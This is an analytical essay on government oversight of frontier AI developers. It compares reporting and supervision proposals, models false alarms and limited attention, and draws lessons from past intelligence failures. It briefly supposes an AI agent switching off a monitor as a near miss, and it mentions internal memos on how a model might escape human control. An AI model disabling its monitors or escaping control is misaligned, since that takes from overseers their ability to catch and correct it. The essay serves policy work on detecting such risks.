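Developers concentrate their safety tests around the release of new models. Bennett expects the most serious risks to arise earlier, during internal deployment, when the most advanced models help to develop the next ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan make a similar point. They think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. A drug maker can rarely make a drug more dangerous once it has left the factory, so regulators can concentrate on approving it. But if a bank's internal processes fail, a safe product can become risky overnight.

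This is a strong argument against rules that apply mainly at release, but not against targeted collection, because officials can also track a few chosen indicators continuously. ARI proposes adapting the system of reports that public companies file for investors. Each developer would send the government confidential figures on the automation of its research every quarter, and would report any material change within four business days of discovering it. The filings would rely on figures that an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work, with companies' own estimates only as a supplement. ARI singles out automated research partly because it could accelerate every other risk, and partly because human oversight shrinks as automation grows.

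Under these rules, the government would probably hear about the surge in agents' work at Norwell by week 5, provided Norwell's managers agreed that the change was material. The test score did not trigger an alert until week 13.

### Officials' limited time

Even people who favour regulating whole companies accept that officials can examine only so much. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect time and technical competence to be in short supply even with unlimited funding, which is one reason they would cover only the largest developers. ARI doubts that the government could continuously examine every developer for every risk as the industry grows. It would let accredited private examiners share the work if a reliable market for them develops.

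Bennett replies that there are few enough frontier developers for a government to afford a dedicated team for each. He admits that these teams would still depend on the company's own summaries, but argues that this problem is worse under other kinds of regulation. His argument is persuasive about evasion, because officials with fewer rights to information are less likely to catch a company that hides something. He is less persuasive on whether officials would notice what matters, since a team that receives 300 pages a week can overlook a figure that would have been the only item in a narrower report. AI tools could read much of the material, but someone would still have to judge which flagged passages were important.

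Whittlestone and Clark warned that a government might set up a measurement body with no real connection to policymakers, and advised starting with small projects that met a specific policy need. Their plan is broad, but this advice favours choosing indicators, at least at the start.

### Enforcement and abuse

A narrow duty is easier to enforce. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposes that the largest developers publish a safety framework, summarise their tests when they deploy a model, and certify that they follow the framework. Lying about compliance would be illegal. The company argued that this would focus enforcement on deliberate misconduct and make existing whistleblower protections apply. A court can decide more easily whether a statement was false than whether a company was careful enough.

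But such a duty is easy to enforce partly because it requires so little. A developer could publish a weak framework and follow it without breaking any law. Outsiders would also struggle to detect a lie without an insider's help or some power to check the developer's claims.

In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) went further and wrote that transparency alone was "not sufficient". It now proposed that developers publish a report every six months on four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. Independent evaluators would see the full reports and could question the company. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the Anthropic paper that introduced the framework, also supported giving governments the legal authority to block dangerous deployments. Anthropic would have to follow these rules too, so its change of position is better evidence of what a developer will accept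 than of what gives early warning.

The objection that officials could abuse wide access is harder to answer. An official with access to everything could use an embarrassing email against a company for political reasons, or overwhelm the company with requests for documents. A narrow duty to provide information gives officials fewer opportunities for such abuse. Wills lists arbitrary decisions among the dangers of supervision, and IFP rules out any policy that would create a regulatory apparatus likely to be misused.

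However, limits on collection offer little protection if officials can already stop a release. The United States has no federal supervisor for AI developers, yet according to ARI, the Trump administration regularly blocks releases of frontier models on criteria it has not specified.

Lawmakers could therefore limit what officials may do separately from what they may see. One option in Anthropic's 2026 framework would let an agency seek penalties only for listed violations, and never based on its own assessment of risk. The drawback is that officials could not act on a danger they had noticed but the company and its evaluator had missed. ARI would allow emergency orders when severe harm is imminent, but an order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

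### Tying an indicator to an action

Officials who choose an indicator in advance can also agree then on what will happen if it crosses a threshold. Under IFP's approach to automated AI research, the government would specify which research activities pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a developer crossed a threshold, officials would consider ways to shift its researchers and computing power towards safety work, stronger defences for society or wider use of existing models. IFP thinks concrete thresholds could help opposing camps compromise, because some of their disagreement is about how much acceleration is possible. People who expect no dangerous acceleration lose little by accepting a threshold they think no company will reach.

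Such a plan would help with the last two steps of the warning chain, decision and response, because officials would not have to wait for a warning before debating what to do. It would not help if the underlying figure were wrong or missing. IFP does not propose values for its thresholds and leaves that to CAISI. IFP would require disclosure on subjects such as risk management and incidents, but it opposes legal mandates to publish many of the relevant figures, such as how a company divides its computing power between tasks or how often humans review the work of AI. It would rely on companies to volunteer the rest, so a company could stop publishing a figure just as it became alarming.

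Any chosen measure may also become less useful or turn out to measure the wrong thing. Casper and colleagues cite a systematic study which found that many tests meant to show whether AI systems are harmless largely reflected the systems' general capabilities. Anthropic rejected rigid government standards in 2025 because evaluation methods go out of date within months. The same reasoning counts against a fixed indicator, unless someone with the authority to replace it also sees enough of the company to know that it has stopped working.

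### Disagreements about facts and about trust

Several of these disputes are about facts. Advocates disagree about how often danger signs would appear outside any sensible list of indicators, how much developers would game a fixed report, and whether officials would notice an important fact among hundreds of others. Evidence from other fields can help answer these questions, though not conclusively for AI.

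Other disputes are about trust, and better evidence on warning would not resolve them. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the full paper behind Wills's essay, argues that supervision is justified only if it can achieve the aim, no other form of regulation can, and the aim is important enough to outweigh the risk of giving officials discretion. Whether supervisors would catch what a fixed report misses is mostly a factual question, but how much risk of abuse to accept in return is a political judgement. People who agree about the danger from AI might still judge that risk differently depending on who holds office.

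Legislators may leave that judgement to the supervisors. Tarullo (2026), a former governor of the Federal Reserve, points out that Congress has never told supervisors how safe they should try to make banks. Supervisors have therefore had considerable discretion over which practices to restrict.

Some critics fear that requirements to document risks would lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence is supposed to work in a democracy. Their reply assumes that officials act on evidence in good faith, which some of the critics doubt. Winter and Bullock call it reasonable to worry about unaccountable agencies, and they would limit the agencies' authority and keep them answerable to Congress and the White House. These safeguards would not reassure anyone whose main fear is the White House.

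Views on access also depend on trust in companies. People who expect developers to hide bad news will want officials to have access to the original documents and the staff who wrote them, while those who expect developers to describe their own risks candidly will see little reason for officials to look beyond the reports.

### Light reports with the power to look deeper

In practice, most of these proposals combine a routine flow of information with some way to look deeper.

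| Proposal | Routine information | Deeper access |
|---|---|---|
| Wills | Regular reports on activities, safety measures and test results | Officials request more, review documents and observe meetings |
| Bennett | Frequent reports, automated data and regular meetings | Periodic examinations of a single subject, and spot checks |
| Winter and Bullock | Confidential reports to government, plus less sensitive public disclosures | Audits by the government or independent auditors |
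| ARI | Quarterly filings and notice of material changes | A standing oversight team, and extra examinations when there is cause |
| Anthropic (June 2026) | Public risk reports every six months | Independent evaluators who see the full reports and ask questions |
| IFP | Voluntary figures, plus compulsory disclosures on risk management | Government staff working inside the companies |

This mixed design settles much of the dispute. Officials receive regular reports short enough to read, and companies have less reason to game them because an examiner may check the underlying records. Few advocates of chosen indicators would object to a follow-up question when a report looks false.

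The design leaves open when officials should look deeper. ARI would allow an extra examination if a filing, an incident report or a whistleblower raised concern. These triggers are themselves indicators, so a danger that did not appear in any of them would not prompt an extra examination.

According to Bennett, bank examiners look deeper when a question is particularly important or when they suspect that a company's summary is misleading. This relies on the examiners' judgement, so it raises the same worries about attention, capture and abuse. Supervisors also have a motive to hold back, because they try to preserve companies' cooperation by keeping requests easy to meet. Examinations on a fixed schedule depend less on judgement, but a company like Norwell could transform its research between visits.

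Suppose Norwell reports in week 5 that its agents now work three hours for every human hour. An official could send examiners at once, and they might discover in week 6 that human review of the training system had fallen to 40%. Or the official could accept an assurance that researchers were only trying out a new tool, and wait for the quarterly filing. A law that let officials look deeper would permit either choice, but the official would need to know what normal use looks like to see clearly which was better.

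Comparing companies could help establish what is normal. Bennett describes "horizontal" examinations, in which bank supervisors study the same issue at several firms. If experts at four other developers reviewed most changes to their training systems, Norwell's 40% would look strange even without a set threshold. With so few developers, the comparison would be crude, and it would fail if they all cut back on review together. Random spot checks would not require any suspicion, and companies could not easily prepare for them, but most checks would probably find nothing.

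Any rule for when to investigate further therefore involves a trade-off. Officials who investigate every odd figure will soon run out of time and may lose the companies' goodwill, but if they wait for a stronger signal, the next training run may begin before they act. The right balance depends heavily on how often odd figures have innocent explanations.

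## How false alarms and limited attention change the value of information

An unusual figure from a developer may indicate danger or nothing. The chance of danger depends on how common danger is, how often it would produce such a figure, and how often harmless events do. With these three numbers, we can calculate that chance exactly using probability theory, then use decision theory to put a value on the warning. Nobody has measured the numbers for AI developers, so worked examples can only illustrate the reasoning.

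### Rare dangers and false alarms

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alert is real:

P(danger | alert) = P(alert | danger) × P(danger) ÷ P(alert)

The vertical bar means "given". P(danger) is the base rate, the share of all cases in which the danger is present. P(alert) covers every alert, true or false:

P(alert) = P(alert | danger) × P(danger) + P(alert | no danger) × P(no danger)

When the danger is very rare, even a small error rate usually produces more false alarms than true alerts, because harmless cases far outnumber dangerous ones.

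Suppose a developer hands over 1,000,000 records, such as emails, test logs and meeting notes, and ten of them are precursors, meaning early signs of a dangerous development. Officials run a filter that catches 90% of precursors and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else. It produces nine true alerts and about 1,000 false ones. An official who opens one of these alerts has less than a 1% chance of finding a precursor, even though the filter classifies 99.9% of the records correctly.

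Now suppose officials apply the same filter only to 20,000 records from high-risk work, such as changes to the training system, and these records contain seven of the ten precursors.

| | All records | High-risk records only |
|---|---|---|
| Records searched | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Precursors among them | 10 | 7 |
| True alerts | 9 | About 6 |
| False alarms | About 1,000 | About 20 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.9% | 24% |
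| Precursors missed, out of ten | 1 | About 4 |

The restricted search makes each alert about 27 times more likely to be real, but it misses more precursors. How much that matters depends on whether the precursors come from the same danger. If all ten do, officials may need to find only one or two, and the six it finds are plenty. But if each comes from a separate danger, the search cannot catch the three outside the high-risk records. It also depends on someone having known which records were high-risk, which advocates of broad collection doubt.

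Computer security has a similar problem. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small site whose machines log 1,000,000 records a day, 20 of them affected by two attempted break-ins. If a detector caught all 20 and wrongly flagged one harmless record in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alerts would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% would be. The share of real alerts depended much less on how many of the affected records the detector caught. At the lower false-alarm rate, catching 70% of them instead of all would reduce that share only from 66% to 58%.

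### What a warning is worth

An alert that is usually false can still be worth having. The value of information is the expected gain from seeing a signal before acting, compared with making the best choice without it. A signal therefore has value only if it sometimes changes what people do.

Suppose a danger has a 5% chance of occurring and would cause a loss of 100, and a precaution costing 10 would prevent the whole loss. Without any signal, the expected loss from doing nothing is 5, so officials should not pay 10 for the precaution. The precaution becomes worthwhile once the probability of danger exceeds 10%, because the expected loss is then greater than 10.

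Officials might receive any of three reports. A narrow report raises the alarm in 80% of dangerous cases and 10% of safe ones. A wide report covers more subjects and detects more dangers, but its false-alarm rate depends on how well analysts have sorted the material.

| Report | Hits | False alarms | Chance of danger after an alarm | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 80% | 10% | 30% | 2.65 |
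| Wide, badly sorted | 90% | 40% | 11% | 0.25 |
| Wide, well sorted | 95% | 10% | 33% | 3.325 |

The narrow report raises the alarm in 13.5% of all cases (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1), so precautions cost 1.35 on average. It misses a fifth of the dangers, which costs another 1 (0.05 × 0.2 × 100). The total is 2.35 instead of 5, a gain of 2.65.

The badly sorted wide report is worth less than a tenth as much, because officials spend so much on needless precautions. A wide report with a 90% hit rate would be worth more than the narrow one only if its false-alarm rate stayed below about 15%.

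If officials act only when they are more than 50% certain of danger, all three reports are worth nothing, because no alarm makes them that confident. Cutting the narrow report's false alarm rate from 10% to 4% would raise the chance of danger after an alarm to 51% and make the report worth 3.22. Catching more dangers would not help officials this cautious. Officials could also choose a milder first response, such as a visit to the company, which they might be willing to make at 30% certainty.

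A larger possible loss can reverse the ranking of the two reports. If the loss were 1,000 instead of 100, officials should take the precaution even without a report, because the expected loss of 50 would exceed the precaution's cost. A report would then be useful only if the absence of an alarm led them to skip the precaution. When the narrow report raises no alarm, the chance of danger is still 1.2%, above the new threshold of 1%, so officials would take the precaution anyway and the report would be worth nothing. When the badly sorted wide report raises no alarm, the chance is 0.9%, so officials could skip the precaution, and the report is worth 0.75. Noisy wide reporting is therefore easier to defend for catastrophic risks, but only if officials already take precautions by default.

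### Why more information cannot hurt an ideal official

Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, studied when one source of information is at least as useful as another to every decision-maker, whatever the decision. For this to hold, someone with the better source must be able to reproduce the worse one by throwing information away. QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives an example with three possible signals, labelled here as red, amber and green. Anyone who receives them can create a cruder version, with only red and green, by tossing a coin whenever the signal is amber. Someone who has only the cruder version cannot work out which signals were amber.

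Extra information cannot make an ideal decision-maker worse off, because she can always ignore it and choose as before. Suppose that officials receive both the narrow report and the badly sorted wide one, that the loss is again 100, and that the two reports' errors are independent. Officials should then take the precaution only when both reports raise the alarm. Together the reports are worth 2.86, slightly more than the narrow report alone.

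Officials can obtain the full 2.86 by opening the wide report only after an alarm from the narrow one, which happens in 13.5% of cases. When the narrow report raises no alarm, an alarm from the wide one leaves the probability of danger below 3%, which is too low to change the decision. With these numbers, officials need only a light routine report and the power to look deeper when it raises an alarm.

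Blackwell's method leaves many pairs of sources unranked. Blackwell (1953) showed in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* that when there are only two possibilities, such as danger and no danger, the comparison depends on two kinds of error, missed dangers and false alarms. The well-sorted wide report is better than the narrow one for every decision, since it misses fewer dangers and raises no more false alarms. The badly sorted report misses fewer dangers but raises more false alarms, so whether it beats the narrow report depends on the stakes.

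The theorem also assumes that people know how their signals arise. *Value of Partial Information* (Eichberger and Pasichnichenko, 2025) studies people who know this only partly, and relates the value of information to their attitude towards ambiguity. Officials who monitor AI developers also have only partial knowledge, because nobody knows how often, for example, a surge in computing use precedes real trouble. If the narrow report's false-alarm rate could be either 10% or 40%, they cannot tell whether the report is worth 2.65 or nothing.

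### What limited attention changes

Real officials have to read at least some of the material to decide that it is irrelevant, which leaves less time to read other things. Even a small loss of attention can cancel the benefit of extra information. Adding the badly sorted wide report to the narrow one raised the value by only 0.21. If the extra reading had reduced the share of dangers that officials noticed through the narrow report from 80% to 74%, they would have been better off without the wide one.

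Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020), in *Optimal Attention Management*, analyse when an adviser should withhold information. The adviser wants a decision-maker to choose well, but the decision-maker also cares about the effort of learning and absorbs only as much as seems worthwhile. If there are only two possible states of the world, the adviser should disclose everything, because the information can only help to tell the two apart. With three or more, full disclosure may lead the decision-maker to concentrate on the wrong distinctions. In one example, a teacher prepares a student for a test whose answers are "true", "false" or "uncertain". When attention takes fairly little effort, but still some, the teacher gets the best results by presenting some clearly true or false answers as uncertain, so that the student concentrates on the rest.

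Monitoring an AI developer involves far more than two states, because officials worry about stolen weights, biological weapons, automated research and other dangers at once. The model therefore gives some support to short reports. But the adviser in the model knows how likely each state is and which distinctions matter, while the designer of a reporting form for AI developers does not, and could leave out a fact that later proves vital.

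The decision-maker in Lipnowski and colleagues' model also uses limited attention sensibly, whereas real people get bored. Axelsson believed, though not on the basis of an experiment, that frequent false alarms would teach security staff to ignore every alert, even if there were few enough to investigate them all. *The US Intelligence Community Is Caught in a Collector's Trap*, an opinion piece in Defense One, argues that American agencies have responded to each failure by collecting more information, although their analysts already had more than they could make sense of.

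### When penalties produce too many reports

The law can also encourage companies to report so much that their reports become useless. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, modelled this problem in banking, where banks must report transactions that look like money laundering. The model has one bank, one transaction and a government, which act in the following order:

1. The bank decides whether to pay for monitoring, which gives it an imperfect clue about whether the transaction is illegal.
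2. If it has monitored the transaction, the bank decides whether to file a report, which also costs something. The report is a bare flag that cannot convey how suspicious the bank is.
3. The government sees whether there is a report and decides how hard to investigate.
4. If investigators prove money laundering that the bank did not report, the bank pays a fine. It pays nothing for reporting an innocent customer.

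If the fine is very low, the bank does not monitor. In a middle range, it monitors and reports only what looks suspicious. Above that range, it reports everything, because even an innocent-looking transaction might turn out to be laundering. Investigators then catch no more launderers than if the bank had reported nothing, and society is worse off than with no fines because the bank has paid for useless monitoring and paperwork.

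Suppose that 5% of transactions involve money laundering and that the bank's clue about each transaction is right 90% of the time. If the bank reports only suspicious transactions, the probability that a reported transaction involves laundering rises from 5% to 32%. If it reports everything, the probability stays at 5%.

Takáts draws two surprising conclusions. The first is that fines should fall as money laundering becomes more harmful. The government will then investigate harder, so a bank that stays silent is more likely to be found out, and a smaller fine is enough to make it monitor. The second is that cheaper reporting can make matters worse, because the cost of filing discourages pointless reports. With the figures above, a fine can produce selective reporting only if monitoring costs no more than 7.6 times as much as filing. Takáts therefore suggests charging banks a per-report fee,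 which the government could return to the industry as a whole.

The evidence for the model is mixed. Takáts found American figures consistent with it. But in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) found that inspections led Italian banks to file more reports, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. Pressure on companies therefore does not inevitably produce noise. Unlike fines for failing to report, inspections may allow regulators to notice careless filing.

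AI developers also differ from the bank in Takáts's model. The bank reports on its customers, so Takáts treats it as an honest informant, but a developer mostly reports on itself and may prefer to say nothing. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Too few reports therefore seem a more likely problem in California than too many.

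Flooding is a greater risk where a law combines heavy fines with a vague duty. If Australia required reports of all "misaligned behaviour" without defining it, developers might report every time an agent ignored an instruction. Asking them to rate the seriousness of each case would help, because the flooding in Takáts's model depends on reports that flag a case and give no further information. But a company worried about fines might rate every case as serious.

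### Nine developers and millions of records

Critics of mass surveillance have long relied on base rates. Schneier (2006), in *Terrorists, Data Mining, and the Base Rate Fallacy*, quoted a calculation by Floyd Rudmin, who assumed there were 1,000 terrorists among 300 million people in the United States. If surveillance identified 40% of the terrorists and wrongly flagged 0.01% of everyone else, it would flag about 30,000 innocent people, and only 1.3% of the suspects would be terrorists. Even with a 90% hit rate and a tenth as many false alarms, 23% of the suspects would be terrorists, and Rudmin concluded that the surveillance was useless.

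Rudmin's arithmetic is correct but does not establish the conclusion. Rudmin wanted a probability close to certainty. Readers who commented on Schneier's post replied that surveillance might be only the first step in choosing whom to examine, and that its value depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. On Rudmin's less favourable figures, surveillance would still narrow the search from one person in 300,000 to one in 76.

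Jonas and Harper (2006) put more weight on those costs in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, arguing that investigating millions of innocent people would threaten civil liberties and take investigators away from genuine leads.

The base-rate objection is much weaker when officials are judging companies. If they judged each of nine frontier developers every quarter, they would make 36 judgements a year. If the chance of danger were 5% each time and officials had the narrow report, they would get three or four false alarms a year and could look into all of them. Asking a company about a suspicious record is also usually less harmful than investigating an innocent person for terrorism.

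Inside each company, though, the objection applies almost in full. Officials cannot observe danger directly, so they must infer it from records. If each of the nine developers handed over a million records a month, with ten precursors among them, the filter would produce about 9,000 alerts a month. At half an hour per alert, reviewing them would take about 28 people working full time. A government could afford that, but the reviewers would find nothing in more than 99 of every 100 alerts and might stop looking carefully. If officials searched only the high-risk records, one person could review all the alerts.

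Jonas and Harper's other main objection, that there are too few similar cases to train a reliable filter on, may be more serious for AI. Credit card companies learn to spot fraud from thousands of known cases a year, whereas major terrorist attacks are rare and differ from one another. There are even fewer examples of AI catastrophes. Looking for anything unusual would be a poor substitute in an industry whose working habits change from month to month.

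Taipale (2007), in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, answered that investigators can look for the more common activities that precede an attack, such as identity theft or buying weapons. The equivalent at an AI developer might be a near miss, such as an agent switching off a monitor without doing any damage. Near misses give officials more cases to learn from, but nobody yet knows which kinds tend to precede something worse.

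### What AI reviewers could change

Taipale also argued that real detection systems work in stages, unlike the kind the critics had in mind. A cheap filter with a low threshold makes the first selection, ideally from a group more likely than average to contain real cases. Investigators then apply a more accurate and expensive test only to the cases it selects. When that test confirms a case, they can follow its links to others that the filter missed. Taipale cited research on model systems in which this method greatly reduced false alarms while missing almost no real cases, but acknowledged that it still needed testing in practice.

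An AI model that reads documents could carry out the more accurate test. Suppose a model examined the 1,009 alerts from a million records and passed on 90% of the true alerts and 5% of the false ones. Officials would receive about 58 alerts, of which eight would be real. They would have about twice as many alerts to read as in the search limited to high-risk records, but they would find more precursors, and nobody would have to guess in advance which records were high-risk. If AI reviewers worked this well, officials' limited time would be a much weaker argument for collecting less.

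These figures assume that the AI reviewer does not repeat the filter's mistakes. If both flagged the same harmless phrases, the second stage would remove few false alarms. Both might also miss the same precursors, especially kinds that nobody had described to them. A reviewer built on the monitored company's own model could share the weaknesses of the systems it was checking.

AI will probably also give officials more to read. Axelsson expected faster computers to produce more log records without a matching rise in intrusions, which would lower the base rate. AI agents that work around the clock could have the same effect. If harmless records grew tenfold while the number of precursors stayed at ten, officials would receive about 500 false alarms along with the same eight true alerts. Takáts similarly warned that new technology could encourage excessive reporting by making it cheaper. With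 AI, a report might take almost no work to write while people would still have to check the facts carefully, and companies would then find it easier to report everything.

Even in the more favourable case, with 58 alerts, about six out of seven would be false. Officials who insisted on being more than 50% certain before acting would not follow up any of them, so an AI reviewer would help only if officials were willing to make low-effort inquiries on weaker evidence.

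## Salience, response and missing information in past intelligence failures

Past surprises show how some officials have treated uncertain warnings. Before Pearl Harbor, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, a government already had much of the relevant information. In two other cases, both about Iraqi weapons, governments had too little information or relied on wrong information.

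### Pearl Harbor

Before Japan attacked the US fleet in Hawaii on 7 December 1941, American intelligence officers could read top-secret Japanese codes. In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), Wohlstetter asked how a country with so many warnings could have been so unprepared. By the end of November, when peace talks had stalled, officials in Washington knew that an attack was coming somewhere. They thought Southeast Asia was the most likely target, according to the 9/11 Commission's chapter *Foresight-and Hindsight*. But they had also intercepted messages that pointed to Japanese interest in Hawaii. A congressional review later blamed the intelligence offices of the War and Navy Departments for missing the significance of messages from Tokyo to Honolulu, according to Gomez's *What We Mean When We Call Something an Intelligence Failure* (2025).

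Wohlstetter's explanation distinguishes signals from noise. A signal is a piece of evidence that points to the coming event, and noise is the mass of incomplete and conflicting evidence around it. History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* gives examples of the noise, such as reports that Japan might attack Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines. Earlier false alarms had made the Americans less alert. Planners also found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win.

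One vital fact missing before the attack on Pearl Harbor was that a Japanese fleet was near Hawaii. Nobody in the American defence establishment suspected this, as Northridge points out in *Pearl Harbor*, a CIA article. Grabo, in *Warning Intelligence*, written after 30 years as a warning analyst for the US Defense Department, argues that a full search with the available reconnaissance forces could have prevented the disaster. On this account, poor analysis led to the failure to collect information, because commanders did not look for a fleet they did not expect. An AI regulator with the power to demand any document from a developer could likewise miss vital information if it sees no reason to ask for it.

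The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, quoted on the blog SKMurphy, that surprise also happens because people often wait to act until they are sure the moment has come, and by then it is usually too late. He also included dangers that everyone assumes somebody else is handling, which is a fair description of what happened in 2001.

### 11 September 2001

In the months before the September 11 attacks, in which al-Qaeda hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people, senior US officials had general warnings and lower-level staff had specific leads. The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry, found that nobody working on the leads connected them to the warnings.

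The warnings were frequent and alarming. *The System Was Blinking Red*, the 9/11 Commission's chapter on the summer of 2001, reports more than 40 articles about Osama bin Laden in the president's daily intelligence briefings between 20 January and 10 September. An article on 6 August was the 36th that year on bin Laden or al-Qaeda, but the first about a possible attack inside the United States. President Bush told the commission that he had regarded it as historical and had been heartened that 70 FBI investigations were under way. Few of the summer's reports specified a time, place, method or target, and most suggested an attack overseas.

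The leads were much more specific:

| Lead | Who held it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2000: Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected terrorist, had a US visa, and his companion Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles | CIA | The CIA did not have them put on a watchlist until late August 2001 |
| July 2001: an FBI agent in Phoenix suspected that bin Laden was sending students to US flight schools | FBI | No manager at headquarters saw the memo before the attacks |
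| August 2001: Zacarias Moussaoui, an extremist with little knowledge of flying, wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747 | FBI's Minneapolis office, then the CIA's director | FBI headquarters declined to seek a special warrant to search his laptop |
| 28 August 2001: "Mukhtar", a man who appeared to be planning attacks, was Khalid Sheikh Mohammed | CIA's bin Laden unit | Nobody connected this with a June report that Mohammed was recruiting people to attack the United States |

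Mihdhar and Hazmi both became hijackers. The FBI began looking for Mihdhar in August, but an analyst marked the request "routine", which gave the New York office 30 days to respond. The office assigned it to one agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. Because officials misunderstood the rules on sharing intelligence, they also kept experienced criminal investigators out of the search.

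Some of the information was already in a database. In late 1999 the National Security Agency intercepted communications about men named Khalid and Nawaf. A search of its own earlier records would quickly have given Nawaf's full name, but the agency saw its job as answering requests, and nobody asked for this search. Collecting information is therefore of little use if no one is responsible for searching it.

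A short list of indicators, chosen in advance, might have made the information the agencies already had more salient. Since 1941, intelligence agencies had developed a method for avoiding surprise: imagine how an enemy might attack, list the telltale signs, collect information on those signs, and prepare defences. The commission found that the agencies had rarely applied this method to al-Qaeda, except in their work on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. If analysts had considered hijacked aircraft as weapons, they would soon have seen that the terrorists needed someone able to fly a large jet. Flight training would then have been an obvious indicator, and both the Phoenix memo and Moussaoui's arrest would have matched it.

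But the commission picked that indicator after the attacks. In 1999, analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration had described a possible suicide hijacking and judged it unlikely. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, testified that a warning about one would have been hard to spot among tens or even hundreds of thousands of others. A list of indicators drawn up in 2000 might have included flight training, since al-Qaeda already used suicide vehicles. But it would also have had to cover truck bombs, attacks from boats and many other methods, so the agencies would have had many other indicators to follow.

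US agencies responded to the general warnings much more strongly overseas than at home. Overseas, the military raised its alert to the highest level in six countries, the State Department closed the embassy in Yemen, and operations against al-Qaeda cells involved 20 countries. At home, officials from several agencies attended a briefing on 5 July and left believing that they could not send advisories to their field offices. Nobody asked these officials what they planned to do. An official told the commission that agencies working overseas had a "playbook" for such threats, while the domestic agencies had none. The contrast suggests that advance plans help officials act on vague warnings, although officials also had more reason to act overseas because most of the reported threats were there.

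The government had mobilised at home once before, in December 1999, when border officials caught Ahmed Ressam bringing explosives in from Canada, apparently to bomb Los Angeles airport. The story led the television news for a week, and warnings reached local police departments and airport managers who did not normally see them. The commission attributes the alertness of those weeks partly to existing worries about computer failures at the millennium, and at least as much to shared information about a real person. In the summer of 2001, most of the warnings were secret, and no arrest had made the danger concrete.

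Better handling would not necessarily have stopped the attacks. The commission did not think that the Phoenix memo would have uncovered the plot or that watchlisting alone would have prevented it. It thought that detaining Mihdhar and Hazmi could have derailed the plan, but that investigators would have needed luck as well as skill to find them in time.

### 7 October 2023

Israel's leaders had Hamas's battle plan more than a year before Hamas carried it out, according to press reports that Gomez cites. The plan was about as relevant as any document a government could collect. Some months before the attack, intelligence officers also warned that Hamas was training for a large assault, but military leaders dismissed their assessments as "fantasies".

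The leaders were confident for several reasons. Gomez reports that in 2021 the Israeli military judged the chance of an invasion from Gaza negligible and shifted the focus of intelligence from Hamas's personnel to its rockets. Commanders trusted the border barrier to keep attackers out. Political leaders were more concerned about the West Bank, and the army moved units there from the Gaza border.

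The Israeli military's own inquiries, published in February 2025, reached similar conclusions. For years, officers had believed that Hamas did not want a full-scale war and could not carry out an attack on that scale. On the night before the attack they noticed several unusual signs, including Hamas fighters switching to Israeli SIM cards, but found innocent explanations for them. The inquiries are an incomplete account because they covered the military's conduct but not the decisions of political leaders.

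A plan shows what an organisation would like to be able to do, but not whether or when it will try. To judge whether Hamas would act, and when, Israel needed current information about the people who would carry out the plan, but it had given them less attention since 2021. It was monitoring the threat from rockets while Hamas prepared a different kind of attack. Advocates of broad collection expect this kind of failure from a short list of indicators. But Israel had obtained the plan through wider collection, and the plan made little difference because officers judged it by the same assumption that had narrowed the list.

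Officials at an AI regulator would face a similar difficulty with a developer's internal memo on how a model might escape human control. The memo could be a sign of danger or come from a routine exercise by the safety team.

### Iraq's hidden nuclear programme

After the 1991 Gulf War, US intelligence agencies discovered that they had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme and failed to identify all of its chemical weapons stores. This shook them badly, according to the WMD Commission's *Overview of the Report*, from a later official inquiry into US intelligence on weapons of mass destruction.

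Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had missed the programme too. As a signatory of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Iraq declared what nuclear material it had and where, and the inspectors visited those places to check that the material was still there. Iraq did its secret work elsewhere, including in other buildings at Tuwaitha, a research centre that the inspectors regularly visited. After the war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider access, and they found that Iraq had been trying several methods of enriching uranium for a bomb.

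The failure here was in collection. Inspectors were checking only what Iraq had chosen to tell them, so officials had no important report that they had failed to read. Better analysis of the accounts for declared material would have revealed little about buildings Iraq had not declared.

The IAEA's member states responded by widening what inspectors could look for. In 1992 the IAEA's board reaffirmed that the agency could ask for special inspections of undeclared sites. In 1997 it approved the Model Additional Protocol, an extra, voluntary agreement. Countries that accept it must also declare uranium mines, factories that make parts for enrichment machines, exports of certain equipment, and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors may visit many more places, often with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium. The agency's analysts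 compare the declarations with satellite images, trade data and published research.

This change broadened the range of subjects that nuclear monitoring covers and the right to follow up, but the monitoring is still meant only to detect one specific danger, the secret production of nuclear weapons. It is more like a longer, better-designed list of indicators than an open-ended search for trouble. The agency also learned to test whether a declaration was complete as well as accurate. Few of the AI reporting rules now in force include such a test.

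Better collection did not guarantee a response. In 1992 the IAEA analysed samples from North Korea and found evidence that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. The agency asked for a special inspection of two more sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### The false alarm about Iraq

By 2002 US analysts were determined not to underestimate Iraq again. In a National Intelligence Estimate that October, the most authoritative kind of US assessment, they concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, had a larger biological weapons capability than before the Gulf War, and had stockpiled 100 to 500 metric tons of chemical weapons. The WMD Commission found these conclusions were wrong.

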